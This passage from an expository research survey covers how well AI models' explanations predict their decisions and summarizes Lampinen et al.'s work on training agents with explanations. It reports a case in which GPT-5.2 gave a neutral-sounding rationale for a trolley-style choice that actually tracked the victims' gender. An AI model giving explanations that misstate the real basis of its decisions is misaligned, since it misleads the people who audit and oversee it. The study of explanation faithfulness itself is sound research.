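where A₁ is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and A₀ their accuracy without it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its decision that an outsider cannot work out from the case. Predictions based on the models' reasoning instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

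But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

The comparison cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids absurd cases, such as medically impossible patients, but limits what the test can show about proxies. If two features are perfectly correlated in the data, an explanation that names the wrong one will predict just as well.

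### Training agents to predict explanations

Explanations can also be part of an agent's training. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects in simulated rooms. The agents received a reward for the right choice and, as a separate task, had to predict explanations that the environment generated, such as that a choice was right because the object was the only green one. The agents received no explanations at test time. Those trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time, while those trained without them did worse and barely beat chance in the 3D version.

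A second experiment tested what agents learn when any of several features identifies the right object during training. The right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, much like the crossed tests for robots. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, the easiest feature. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, including when it was shape or texture, compared with 25% expected from picking at random among the four objects. Each condition had three training runs.

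Explanations also helped agents run experiments. In another task, only one feature determined the reward in each episode, and the agents had three trials to identify it before a fourth trial worth ten times as much. In each of the first three, they could use a "magic wand" to change one object's colour, shape or texture. Agents trained with explanations learned to use the wand to identify the right feature, but agents trained on reward alone did not.

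Predicting random explanations unrelated to the objects in the room gave the agents no benefit, so the extra prediction task was not enough on its own. Receiving explanations as input instead of predicting them didn't help either.

In the experiment with three matching features, the reward didn't favour any of them, so the explanation determined which one the agent should use. Whoever writes the explanations must therefore already know what the task requires, as with the judge of unnecessary searches. The explanation an agent predicts also isn't necessarily the reason for its choice. Separate parts of the network produce the explanation and the choice, as with the actor and critic in the coin game, and an agent trained to predict explanations about shape could still base its choice on something else in up to 15% of the test cases.
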